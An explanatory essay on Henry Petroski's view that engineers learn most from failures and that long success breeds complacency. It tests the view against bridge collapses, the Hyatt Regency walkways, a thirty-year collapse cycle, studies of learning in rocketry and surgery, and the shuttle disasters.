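# Henry Petroski on learning from engineering failures, and the use of his argument in AI safety

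## What did Petroski argue, and why might a failure teach more than a success?

Henry Petroski (1942–2023) was an American engineer and historian of engineering who argued that designers learn mostly from things that break. He led a group at Argonne National Laboratory that studied cracks in the piping of nuclear power plants, then moved to Duke University in 1980, where he became professor of both civil engineering and history. Writers on AI safety have since used his argument to argue that a record of trouble-free deployments does not show that the next system is safe.

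Petroski's first book on the subject was *To Engineer Is Human* (1985). Weingardt (2006), in *America's Poet Laureate of Technology*, quotes him as saying that he had practised and taught engineering for years but still could not explain it to the satisfaction of colleagues in other fields, and that a string of embarrassing failures around 1980 had made some laypeople doubt that engineers had their technology under control. One of these laypeople was a neighbour, who asked how the walkways of a Kansas City hotel could have collapsed and then listed other famous disasters. The computer scientist Alex Groce retells this story in reviewing Petroski's books for an audience of software engineers.

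Petroski argued that engineers design to avoid failure, so nobody understands a design without understanding how it could fail. He also wrote that the lessons of disasters can advance engineering knowledge more "than all the successful machines and structures in the world", and that failures appear inevitable after prolonged success, because success encourages lower margins of safety. Novel Investor's notes on *To Engineer is Human* reproduce both passages.

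Petroski made two claims, which he often combined. "It's the failure that leads to success, while prolonged success leads to failure," he told an audience in 2012, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Success and Failure in Engineering*. The first claim, that *failures are informative*, is about evidence. An engineer can learn more from a structure that failed than from one that stood. The second claim, that *success breeds failure*, is about behaviour. After a long run of structures that stand, engineers trim their margins and stretch their methods until something falls. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a profession that read every accident report and never trimmed a margin would learn from its failures without its successes leading to new ones.

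In *Success through Failure* (2006), Petroski keeps both claims and applies them to almost anything people make. According to Publishers Weekly's review, his examples run from the packaging of a painkiller to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, and he treats every limitation as a fault to be repaired, such as the limited length of a wooden pointer, which led to the laser pointer. This is a much broader use of "failure" than the ordinary engineering one, in which a structure or system fails when it doesn't do what its designers meant it to do, whether or not it collapses. By that standard, a wooden pointer hasn't failed just because its reach is limited. Petroski also advises designers to start from possible failures rather than past successes, because doing so is "always far more likely to succeed", as quoted in *Worth Reading*, a post on an engineers' forum.

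### Design as hypothesis, and the factor of safety

Both claims rest on Petroski's view that a design is a hypothesis. In *Reference Guide on Engineering Practice and Methods*, a chapter he wrote in 2000 to help American judges weigh expert testimony, he asks the reader to imagine a city that wants a bridge over a river wider and deeper than any that engineers have yet crossed. The engineer has to extrapolate from shorter bridges in shallower water, perhaps with a sketch on the back of an envelope. The sketch is the hypothesis that a bridge of this kind will stand and do its job. The mathematics starts only after the sketch, because the equations need a shape to work on. The engineer can then calculate whether the cables can hold up their own weight, and whether they can also hold a deck and rush-hour traffic.

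*To Engineer Is Human* treats a bridge's design as a hypothesis that the bridge will stand. The engineer tries to disprove it on paper by finding the part that would break, changing it, and trying again until they can't imagine another way for the bridge to fail. The bridge may still have a weakness that nobody thought of, so the test continues after it opens. Each day the bridge stands is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, while a single collapse refutes it. Karl Popper had said much the same about scientific theories.

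Engineers allow for problems they haven't imagined by using a *factor of safety*, the load a structure can bear divided by the load they expect it to bear. Novel Investor gives the example of a rope that can lift 6,000 pounds but is used to lift 1,000, for a factor of 6. It is also called the "factor of ignorance", since it covers bad steel, poor maintenance, overloading and whatever else the calculation left out. But engineers calculate the factor for a particular way of failing, so they can't calculate one for a failure nobody has thought of. The Princeton engineer David Billington puts the Washington Monument's factor at 9 against the stone at its base being crushed, but only 3.5 against cracking in the wind.

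The rope also shows how success could breed failure. Say that it never breaks, and that its owner decides a factor of 6 is wasteful and starts lifting 2,000 pounds, then 3,000. Meanwhile wear has cut its real strength to 2,400 pounds. The lifts at 1,000 and 2,000 pounds all go well and give no hint of the wear. The first lift at 3,000 breaks the rope. Petroski thought whole professions behave like this owner, raising the factor after an accident and lowering it when accidents stop, and he expected "cyclic occurrences of structural failures" as a result. (He later pointed to major bridge failures about thirty years apart.)

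### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The hotel that prompted the neighbour's question had been open for about a year. Three walkways crossed its atrium on steel rods hanging from the roof. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung to one side on its own rods. On the evening of 17 July 1981, the fourth-floor walkway came down on top of the second-floor one in the crowded atrium, killing 114 people. The federal count was 113, but BTW Media explains that later Missouri records use 114.

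The cause was the way the rods were connected to the beams. Let P be the load that one walkway puts on one hanging point. In the original drawings, a single rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam and then the second-floor beam, with a nut and washer under each. The upper part of the rod had to carry 2P, but each nut supported only its own walkway, so each connection carried P. The steel fabricator's shop drawings replaced this rod with two, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and another from the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. The lower walkway now hung from the upper one, as if one of two people holding a rope had let go and held on to the other's ankles instead. The rods carried the same loads as before, but the nut under the fourth-floor beam now had to support both walkways, a load of 2P.

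The shop drawings bore the review stamps of the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect. It would be natural to conclude that a sound design had fallen to a careless change. The federal investigators found otherwise. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) gives these figures for the fourth-floor connection, in kips (one kip is 1,000 pounds of force):

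| | One continuous rod (as drawn) | Two rods (as built) |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Strength expected under the building code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Average strength, estimated from tests | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Tested strength divided by design load | 1.0 | 0.46 |

The code implied a safety factor of at least 1.67. The original connection had only about 60% of the strength it should have had, which gave it a factor of about 1 and no margin. The change then doubled the load on it. As built, the fourth-floor connections could barely hold the walkways' own weight. The National Bureau of Standards estimated that the most heavily loaded connection carried no more than 21.4 kips that evening, roughly half the design load.

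With the original single rods, no connection would have had to hold more than about 11.5 kips that night, and the walkways would have stayed up, though they would still have violated the building code. The third-floor walkway had the same weak connection, with about 53% of the strength the code implied, and it stayed up. If the fabricator had not changed the rods, the hotel might have operated for decades with three substandard walkways, and people would have considered all three successes.

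The Hyatt case is good evidence that failures are informative. The walkways stood for a year without anyone noticing that their connections were too weak, and the collapse then led investigators to examine the connections, including the ones that had held. The lesson was more about engineering practice than about steel, because the building code already required the strength that the connections lacked. The checking had failed, and BTW Media points to incomplete design information and ambiguous delegation.

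This case is poor evidence that success leads to failure. The Bureau investigated the physical cause and did not study the designers' thinking, but nothing in its findings suggests that years of good results had led engineers to reduce the safety margin. The first drawing already lacked that margin. Engineers can make such a mistake at any point in a cycle of success and failure.

### The *Titanic* that missed the iceberg

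Petroski also used an imaginary case to show how success can breed failure. In a passage from *To Forgive Design* (2012), quoted in *No Success Like Failure* (Dickey, 2012), he asks what would have happened if the *Titanic* had missed the iceberg. Each further crossing would have made its captain, owner and passengers more confident in the ship. Rival lines would have copied it and tried to outdo it with larger, faster ships, using thinner hulls and fewer lifeboats to save money. Northwestern Engineering reports that in his lecture that spring, Petroski added that the copies would have kept the *Titanic*'s faulty bulkheads. Eventually, one of them would have hit an iceberg.

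The logical part of the story is hard to dispute. A crossing without an iceberg does not test what a ship does when it hits one, so any number of such crossings leaves the flaw hidden. The psychological part, that shipowners would have responded to those crossings by cutting lifeboats, is a plausible guess that a thought experiment cannot confirm. The real *Titanic* cannot confirm it either, because it sank on its first voyage, before it had any record of success to make its owners complacent.

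### How much a run of successes can show

The logical part can be made exact. Suppose a ship has the same chance p of sinking on every crossing, and that one crossing has no bearing on the next. The chance of n safe crossings in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find how large p could be before such a run becomes hard to believe, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. After 300 safe crossings the bound is 1%, which means a ship with that record could still have a one in a hundred chance of sinking on each crossing. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million safe crossings.

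Even this bound applies to the next crossing only if that crossing resembles the earlier ones, with the same hull, the same routes and the same chance of ice. Extrapolating to a longer ship with a thinner hull breaks that condition. The new ship is the first trial in a new series, for which n is zero, so the old record can justify confidence in it only through a theory of why the old ship floated. Similarly, if the danger to a bridge is a storm, 300 calm days without a collapse don't bound the risk.

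The arithmetic is also awkward for Petroski's argument. If one of the 300 crossings had ended in a sinking, the same method would give an upper bound of about 4.7/n, or 1.6% instead of 1%. Merely counting a single failure teaches engineers little beyond the fact that the rate is above zero. They learn mainly by taking the wreck apart to find out how it broke.

### Possible and safe, broken and explained

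Petroski sometimes overstated his case. "Success stories don't teach us anything but that they are successes," he said in an interview with the online magazine Faith & Leadership. But a success proves that something can be done, and one of his favourite examples shows how much that can matter. In the 1840s British railway engineers believed that a suspension bridge could not carry trains, because early ones had very flexible decks and wind kept wrecking them. Robert Stephenson spanned the Menai Strait in Wales with enormous iron tubes instead. When he heard that John Roebling was building a railway suspension bridge over the Niagara Gorge, he wrote to Roebling, "if your bridge succeeds, mine is a magnificent blunder". Roebling's bridge opened in 1855 and carried trains. Petroski (2007) calls this a counterexample to the British hypothesis.

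A single case can refute a universal claim, whether that case is a success or a failure. One collapse refutes "this bridge will never fall", and one bridge that stands refutes "no such bridge can stand". How much an outcome teaches depends on how unexpected it was, which information theory measures in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the outcome's probability. If an engineer gives a bridge a 99% chance of standing, the bridge standing provides about 0.014 bits and its falling about 6.6. For someone 99% sure it will fall, the figures are reversed. Petroski's claim that failures are informative therefore holds best in mature fields, where people expect things to work. Even in those fields, a success does not show which features of a design were necessary. Roebling credited his bridge's survival to "Weight, Girders, Trusses, and Stays", and later designers dropped several of these before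 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in 1940.

Failures also give incomplete information. A design rests on many assumptions at once, about loads, materials, workmanship and use, and a collapse shows that at least one was wrong without showing which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about experiments in 1906. Petroski told Faith & Leadership that failures attracted him because "there's no ambiguity. When something fails, it failed." That is true of the fact of a failure, but not of its cause. In Kansas City, the National Bureau of Standards took about ten months to find the cause of the collapse. Its staff weighed the debris, counted people on a videotape, and timed the band's music from a recording to see whether dancing could have shaken the walkways loose (it could not). They also broke copies of the connection in a laboratory to measure its strength. Laboratory failures like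 these are informative too and kill nobody, and somebody could have run the same tests before the hotel opened.

Without that kind of work, people can learn the wrong thing from a failure. After a series of collapses, a British royal commission studied iron railway bridges, and in 1849 it blamed vibration for "crystallizing" the metal, a mistaken account of what engineers now call fatigue. The wrecked suspension bridges are an even better example. Stephenson and other British engineers took them as proof that the form was unfit for railways, while Roebling took them as a list of forces to design against. A suspension bridge that stood settled the disagreement in Roebling's favor.

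## Do bridge collapses show that success leads to failure?

Petroski took his main evidence that success leads to failure from two other engineers, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker. Sibly wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of London on predicting structural failures, and in 1977 he and Walker, his supervisor, published *Structural accidents and their causes*, a study of 143 accidents. They picked out a few large bridges that had fallen even though their designers followed the accepted methods of the day. According to Sean Brady, a forensic engineer who has summarised the study, they concluded that the designers had made the bridges as strong as those methods required, and that the bridges fell because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

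The new behaviour usually comes with size. Early bridges of a type stand because they are small enough that some factor hardly matters, or because their designers know about it and guard against it. Later engineers copy the method but forget the reasons for it and the size at which it stops working. When someone then builds a longer, lighter bridge, the neglected factor can make it collapse.

A column shows how abruptly this can happen. A short column fails by crushing, at a load C that doesn't depend on its length. A long, thin one fails by buckling (bowing sideways), at a load inversely proportional to the square of its length. Suppose a column of length L would crush at C but buckle only at 9C. An engineer who has never seen a column buckle checks only for crushing and puts a load of C/2 on each column, for a factor of safety of 2. As the columns get longer, the buckling load drops to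 2.25C at length 2L, C at 3L, 0.56C at 4L and 0.36C at 5L. The first four columns hold the load and the fifth buckles, although the engineer calculated a factor of safety of 2 for all five.

Joachim Scheer came to a similar view in his book cataloguing bridge failures, which The Happy Pontist reviewed in *Failed Bridges* (2010). He found that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any recent collapses. Engineers had either never considered the problem that caused the collapse or had done something that looks grossly rash in hindsight.

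### From Roebling to Tacoma Narrows

Suspension bridges are the clearest example. Roebling's Brooklyn Bridge had the same defences against wind as his Niagara bridge: a heavy deck, stiffening trusses and diagonal stay cables. Other designers then spent half a century taking them away, a story Petroski tells in NASA's *ASK Magazine*:

| Bridge | Opened | Main span (feet) | What steadied the deck |
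|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | 1883 | 1,595 | Weight, trusses and stays |
| Williamsburg | 1903 | 1,600 | Weight and a very deep truss |
| Benjamin Franklin | 1926 | 1,750 | Weight and a truss |
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,500 | Weight |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | Shallow girders |

Earlier bridges seemed to justify each step. Bridges without stays stood, so the stays looked redundant. Then the George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span and stood without a stiffening truss, so the truss looked redundant too. But the bridge's deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, so the wind could hardly move it.

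Engineers also had a theory that favoured light decks. Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, had helped bring this "deflection theory" into American practice. A cable under heavy tension resists being pulled out of shape, so in a long, heavy span the cables provide much of the stiffness that a truss would. The theory worked well for the steady weight of traffic, but it did not account for wind that could set the deck moving and keep adding energy to the motion.

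Moisseiff had in effect given the Tacoma bridge the slender profile of the George Washington without the weight that made the older bridge safe. The two bridges had about the same ratio of span to depth, but Tacoma's deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, under a fifth as much as the George Washington's. Tacoma was also narrower for its length, with a ratio of length to width of 72, more than twice the older bridge's.

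Engineers had plenty of warnings. Sibly and Walker list suspension bridges that had already moved in the wind, from small undulations on the Golden Gate to "potentially destructive oscillations" on the Thousand Islands Bridge. In 1939 the decks of the new Bronx-Whitestone and Deer Isle bridges also began to undulate. Engineers added cables to steady such decks, but Petroski wrote in American Scientist (2004) that they couldn't agree on where to attach them because they didn't fully understand the motion. Nobody seems to have expected a collapse. The Tacoma deck rose and fell from the start, and people came to drive over it for fun. After four months it began to twist, and it fell within hours in a wind of 42 miles per hour. The investigators concluded that Moisseiff had followed accepted practice.

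The Tacoma collapse supports Petroski's argument about as well as a single case can. Designers removed safeguards because earlier bridges had stood without them. But they also made bridges slender because that was in fashion, and they made the Tacoma bridge narrow because the expected traffic justified only two lanes. In the last year before the collapse, engineers could see several decks moving and carried on, which is closer to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called normalization of deviance than to a run of successes.

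### The other collapses

Robert Stephenson's Dee Bridge at Chester carried a railway on cast-iron girders almost 100 feet long, the longest of their kind. The wrought-iron ties along the girders, which engineers thought added strength, squeezed the girders off-centre and made them more likely to buckle sideways. In May 1847 the railway spread five inches of ballast on the deck, and the bridge collapsed under the next train, killing five people, according to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*. The government inspector had disliked the design. The historian James Sutherland writes that the inspector came close to admitting he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. None of the other cases offers such direct evidence of success making someone less cautious.

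The Tay Bridge in Scotland blew down in a storm in December 1879 with a train of 75 passengers on it. A court of inquiry blamed cross-bracing too weak for the gale, and the engineer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force the bridge might have met that night. Engineers still dispute the cause. Peter Lewis and Ken Reynolds enlarged photographs of the wreckage in 2002 and found many broken lugs, which suggested that passing trains had shaken the structure loose and fatigued the iron. On either account, the Tay is a poor example of a method extended too far, because engineers had already built spans as long as any of its own, even though the whole bridge was the longest in the world.

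Sibly and Walker describe engineers who supply all the strength the accepted method requires, which doesn't fit the Quebec Bridge very well. At 1,800 feet, its cantilever span would have been the longest in the world. In August 1907 its lower steel members buckled during construction, and only 11 of the 86 workers on it survived. Work had continued even though a bend in one steel member had grown from three-quarters of an inch to two and a quarter inches in less than two weeks. The bridge's size contributed to the failure, since the royal commission concluded that engineers didn't know enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically. But the designers also made mistakes that any accepted method would have caught. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, lengthened the span from 1,600 feet, and nobody revised the weights in time. The actual weights were 18 to 30% higher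 than those in the calculations. Cooper also allowed higher stresses than past practice had established. Success did play a part, because other engineers accepted his figures on the basis of his reputation.

In 1970 two bridges built from steel box girders (hollow beams of thin plate) collapsed during construction. The one at Milford Haven in Wales killed four people, and the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne killed 35. The plates buckled because they weren't perfectly flat and because welding had left stresses in them. In *Learning from history*, Firth describes box girders as a relatively new technology that had spread quickly during the 1960s. The engineers had taken the method further than they understood it, but they had had little time to forget anything about it.

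### What a study of accidents leaves out

The cases make the mechanism believable. Tacoma fits it closely, the Dee and the box girders fit reasonably well, Quebec fits in part and the Tay hardly at all. They don't show how often it operates, because Sibly and Walker studied only accidents. Petroski's chapter *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* reports that each collapse happened when spans were growing, decks were getting more slender, confidence in analysis was rising or factors of safety were falling. Only one of these conditions has to hold, so the description would cover most decades of modern bridge building, including many without a famous collapse. The George Washington Bridge was a far larger increase in span than Tacoma, and it is still standing. To find out whether success raises the risk, someone would have to compare the designs that engineers extended safely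 with the ones that fell. Sibly admitted that predicting such accidents would take a great deal of data collection and analysis.

Most bridges fall for more ordinary reasons. Researchers who examined more than 500 American failures from 1989 to 2000 attributed almost 53% to floods and to scour, in which moving water washes the riverbed away from under a bridge's foundations. Collisions and overloading caused another 20%, according to Equipment World's *ASCE offers study on causes of bridge failures between 1989 and 2000*. The rest resulted from design errors or from poor construction, materials or maintenance. Sibly and Walker's mechanism applies to a small class of ambitious structures and does not explain bridge failures in general.

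### The thirty-year cycle

The collapses came in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970, at intervals of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker offered this pattern only as "a point for discussion". They said it might be a coincidence, but also wondered about "a communication gap between one generation of engineer and the next". Petroski went further, suggesting that a major failure comes once in a professional generation, when the engineers who remember the last one have gone and their successors have grown a little complacent.

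Such even gaps would be unlikely if the dates were random. If 1847 and 1970 stay fixed and the three dates between them fall at random among the other 122 years, there are 295,240 possible combinations. Every gap is between 28 and 33 years long in only 140 of them, or about one in 2,100.

Those odds would be impressive if a strict rule had picked out these five dates and no others. But the Tay qualifies only on a generous reading of the rule, and without it the first gap is 60 years. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* also lists 152 entries from 1847 to 1970, spread over 75 years. Those years contain 45 sets of five that start in 1847, end in 1970 and keep every gap between 28 and 33 years. Other collapses form a more regular series than the original. The Dee in 1847, Ashtabula in Ohio in 1876, Quebec in 1907, a bridge near Niagara Falls in 1938 and the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River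 in 1967 have gaps of 29, 31, 31 and 29 years. Collapses in 1850, 1869, 1891, 1911, 1931, 1951 and 1970 form a roughly twenty-year cycle. Sibly would have excluded most of these bridges for good reasons, and there is no need to suppose that he chose his own by date. But with so many collapses available, a little freedom in choosing them is enough to produce a regular series.

The generational explanation also doesn't fit the lifespans of individual design methods. If engineers forget a method's limits, they should do so during the life of that method, and those lives vary a lot. The Tacoma bridge collapsed 57 years after the Brooklyn Bridge opened. The Quebec bridge collapsed 17 years after the opening of the Forth Bridge in 1890, the Scottish railway bridge that made cantilevers popular. Box girders went from novelty to collapse in roughly a decade. The thirty-year interval appears only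 between collapses of different types of bridge. A defender could reply that engineers' caution in general fades over a generation. That's possible, but it is much vaguer than Sibly and Walker's idea about forgotten limits, and harder to check.

### The forecast for 2000

To his credit, Petroski used the cycle to make a prediction. In 1993 he named the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from its towers on straight cables, as the type most likely to fail next. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* summarises the forecast as a catastrophic failure of a major cable-stayed bridge in or around 2000. He had reasons besides the cycle's timing, as cable-stayed bridges seemed to be in much the same position as suspension bridges in 1939. Engineers had first intended the type for spans of up to 1,200 feet and were by then approaching 3,000. The cables were also vibrating unexpectedly,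 often in wind and rain together, and engineers were fitting dampers to stop them.

The year 2000 passed without the collapse. In 2004 Petroski proposed that two footbridges had fulfilled the prediction instead. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris swayed on its opening day in 1999 and closed at once, even though 150 people had danced on it as a test. London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the rate of their footsteps, and designers of footbridges had ignored this force because it had never mattered. On these long, light spans it did. Petroski explained that once the decks began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. (Igor Belykh and colleagues showed in 2021 that walkers can set off the motion without falling into step.)

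The footbridges are an excellent example of the mechanism. A force that had been negligible became decisive as designs grew longer and lighter, and engineers had dismissed earlier warnings, such as the sideways swaying of the Auckland Harbour Bridge under a crowd of protesters in 1975. The footbridges are much less convincing as a fulfilled forecast, because Petroski had predicted a catastrophe in a cable-stayed bridge, and these were an arch and a suspension bridge that wobbled alarmingly but didn't collapse. The Millennium Bridge certainly failed in the engineering sense. But if failures without a collapse count, then the Bronx-Whitestone, Deer Isle and every cable-stayed bridge that needed dampers also count, and the regular thirty-year gaps between failures disappear.

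Petroski was flexible about dates as well. On 1 August 2007 the Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed, killing 13 people. The next day, in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, he said of his forecast that "2007 might still be in the range". He hadn't studied the bridge, and nobody yet knew why it had fallen. Investigators later traced the collapse to gusset plates, the steel sheets that join a truss's beams, which were half as thick as they should have been. Brady reports that Petroski then left Minneapolis out of the cycle, because undersized plates are not a new type of behaviour. By Sibly's criterion he was right, because the plates, like the Hyatt connections, had lacked the required strength since the original design. But a collapse seven years late could have counted as a success for the theory, depending on what investigators found.

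In 2006, Petroski wrote for the American Institute of Steel Construction that either the Millennium Bridge had continued the pattern and the next failure was due around 2030, or the real failure was still to come and "a bit late". He still considered a cable-stayed bridge the likely candidate.

### Cable-stayed bridges since the forecast

Two cable-stayed bridges did collapse with heavy loss of life in 2018. In January, a tower of the unfinished Chirajara bridge in Colombia collapsed, killing nine workers. Investigators blamed a design error that left the lower part of the tower too weak to stop its splayed legs from spreading apart. The main span was under 1,000 feet, which is modest for a cable-stayed bridge. Chirajara is ruled out as an example of success leading to failure on the same grounds as Minneapolis, because the designers simply failed to provide enough strength.

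In August 2018, part of Riccardo Morandi's viaduct in Genoa fell, killing 43 people. It had stood since 1967, and the steel inside its concrete-covered stays had corroded. Sibly and Walker were writing about increasing scale, but Morandi wasn't stretching his method at Genoa, since his earlier bridge at Maracaibo in Venezuela had longer spans. Age and neglected maintenance made the corrosion decisive, though one could argue that it was a new type of behaviour, because the concrete hid it from inspectors, and engineers knew little about how such stays would age. The collapse also doesn't match the predicted dates, the nearest of which were 2000 and 2030.

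An unfinished cable-stayed bridge, the New Haengju in Seoul, had also collapsed in 1992, the year before the forecast. Petroski wrote in 2004 that no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically. Yet he counted the Quebec, Milford Haven and West Gate bridges among the failures, and all three were unfinished when they fell.

Engineers have kept building longer cable-stayed bridges. The Russky Bridge in Vladivostok, which opened in 2012, spans more than 3,600 feet, three times the limit that early developers of the type had in mind. None of the record-setting spans has fallen, which weakens the claim that prolonged success inevitably ends in failure. Engineers saw unexpected motion, as they had in 1939, but this time they studied it and fitted dampers. Petroski worried that the dampers were making engineers too confident, and he may yet be right. Warnings like his may also have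 helped prevent a collapse, in which case the lack of one supports studying failures, even though it counts against his forecast.

Some bridge will almost certainly collapse around 2030. ICE's *Poorly maintained bridges are a ticking time bomb* (2025) counts 66 fatal collapses worldwide since the turn of the millennium, or two to three a year. A collapse would support the cycle only if the bridge was large and of an established type, and its designers had followed accepted practice and extended it to a design that behaved in ways the practice ignored.

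## Do people and organisations in fact learn more from failures?

Petroski chose his bridge examples to illustrate an argument. Other researchers have measured learning directly, in fields where the same people or organisations repeat a task many times and sometimes fail.

### Rockets

The study most favourable to Petroski is Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), which compared how well an organisation's past failures and past successes predicted the result of its next orbital launch. It covered more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while success brought little improvement. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34%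 of what they had learned from successes.

The statistics behind this result may be unsound. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a 2017 paper by Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder, shows that the usual method can find learning in random numbers. Researchers typically predict each outcome from the number of successes and the number of failures so far. A rocket company that never learns might have a fixed 1% chance of failure on every launch. If its history is divided into stretches that each end with a failure, the failure count stays the same within a stretch while the success count rises with each success. The failure therefore always comes when the stretch's success count is at its highest, so successes appear to raise the risk. But the company's risk doesn't rise over its whole history, so the calculation has to offset the apparent effect of successes by making failures appear to lower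 the risk.

These are Petroski's two claims, but the method would support both even in an industry where nobody learned anything. In 1,000 simulated histories without learning, the effects were statistically significant about half the time, when they should have been significant only 5% of the time.

Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. With the usual method, they found about half as much "learning" in the real records as in records with randomly assigned deaths. When they looked only at the effect of recent operations, across more than 111,000 transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning. If anything, a death raised the next patient's risk at the same centre from about 1.2% to 1.9%, with a wide margin of error. They list the rocket study among those that used the flawed method, which makes its result doubtful. They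 did not rerun that study, though, and its other controls may have reduced the problem, so its result has not been refuted.

### Surgeons

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, studied heart surgeons with much the same method and got nearly the opposite result. They looked at 6,516 operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years, starting soon after surgeons began doing bypasses on a beating heart. They counted a patient's death in hospital as a failure, and adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

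| One standard deviation more of | Surgeon's later results |
|---|---|
| Own successes | 46% better |
| Own failures | 76% worse |
| Colleagues' failures | 37.5% better |
| Colleagues' successes | No significant change |

The flaw that Bennett and Snyder found makes a surgeon's own failures look helpful, so it can't explain why they look harmful here. One possible explanation is that a surgeon whose skills are declining will accumulate deaths and go on to have more. The benefit from colleagues' failures is also statistically weak, significant only at the 10% level. KC and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that surgeons put their own failures down to bad luck or a very sick patient, but put other surgeons' failures down to something the surgeon did, which they can then avoid. That's plausible, but hospital records don't show what surgeons were thinking.

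Later studies found that failures can also make performance worse. Sunkee Lee and Jisoo Park followed 307 heart surgeons in California from 2003 to 2018. Neuroscience News' *Do We Really Learn From Failure?* reports that these surgeons improved as their failures accumulated, up to a point, then got worse. The turning point came later for surgeons with elite training or specialist certification. Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2020), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, found that recent failures harmed surgeons' performance, but less when they worked in familiar teams.

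None of this is much of a problem for Petroski's recommendation. Few engineers ever have a bridge of their own collapse, and he wanted them to study other people's failures, the kind that seems to have helped the surgeons.

### A quiz with two answers

Laboratory experiments can make a success and a failure equally informative. *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), by the psychologists Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach, reports five studies in which 1,674 people answered questions with only two possible answers. One task was to guess which of two symbols meant an animal in an invented script. Being told "incorrect" therefore revealed the right answer as surely as being told "correct". Yet people who heard that they were wrong did worse on a later test, and remembered fewer of their own choices, than people who heard that they were right. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that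 failure hurts people's pride, so they stop paying attention. People who saw someone else's results learned as much from failures as from successes.

The finding that people learn less from failure than from success replicates, but the effect is easy to weaken. Keith, Horvath and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 520 people (*Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, 2021). When they described the pay as a reward for right answers, the success group beat the failure group by 1.23 standard deviations, and the failure group did no better than guessing. When they described the same pay as money lost for wrong answers, the gap fell to 0.26, which was not statistically significant. Showing people the correct answer cut the gap from 0.71 to 0.31, though the experiment was too small to be sure of that reduction. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six experiments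 with 1,306 people. The gap vanished when a short explanation of the underlying rule followed the feedback, and in some conditions the people who had failed then learned more.

The gap may also come partly from the scoring. The later test reverses the question, asking for example which symbol means a non-living object. Someone who learned nothing and sticks with their first guess will get this right only if that guess was right. Suppose 40% of each group learn the answer, and 80% of the rest stick with their first guess. The success group will score 88% and the failure group 52%, although both learned equally well. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* makes this objection and reports an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving any feedback. *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures”* defends the original study, accepting that consistency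 matters in some tasks but denying that it explains this study's results. Fishbach (2026) later listed sticking with a first guess among the barriers to learning, in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*. She also points out that people learn more by guessing wrongly and then seeing the answer than by reading the question and answer together.

The word "incorrect" alone gives much less information than an accident report. Engineers who read about the Hyatt walkways learned exactly why the connections had failed, and most of them had no pride at stake.

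### Near misses

The best evidence for Petroski's second claim, that success breeds failure, comes from experiments on near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that people count a near miss as a success and so feel safer after it. In one experiment, participants rated the manager of a space mission that had escaped disaster by luck more favourably than the manager of one that had failed. In another, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover on through a dust storm. All of them saw the same failure statistics, but those who also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed took more risks. They already knew the odds, so this gave them little reason to change their estimate, but the danger felt smaller to them.

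NASA behaved in a similar way. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded and NASA did little to investigate, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Three months later foam hit the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. This time investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes.

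NASA had lost *Challenger* in 1986 after a much longer series of warnings. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned about a twentieth of an inch into one. Engineers accepted the damage because rings with deeper cuts still sealed in tests and there was a second ring as a backup. More rings burned in 1984. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas got past the first ring in two joints. That April it burned through the first ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the second. Managers made the problem a formal reason not to launch, then waived that restriction for every flight that followed.

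All of these shuttles returned safely. On 27 January 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against launching the next morning because freezing weather was forecast. NASA objected, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

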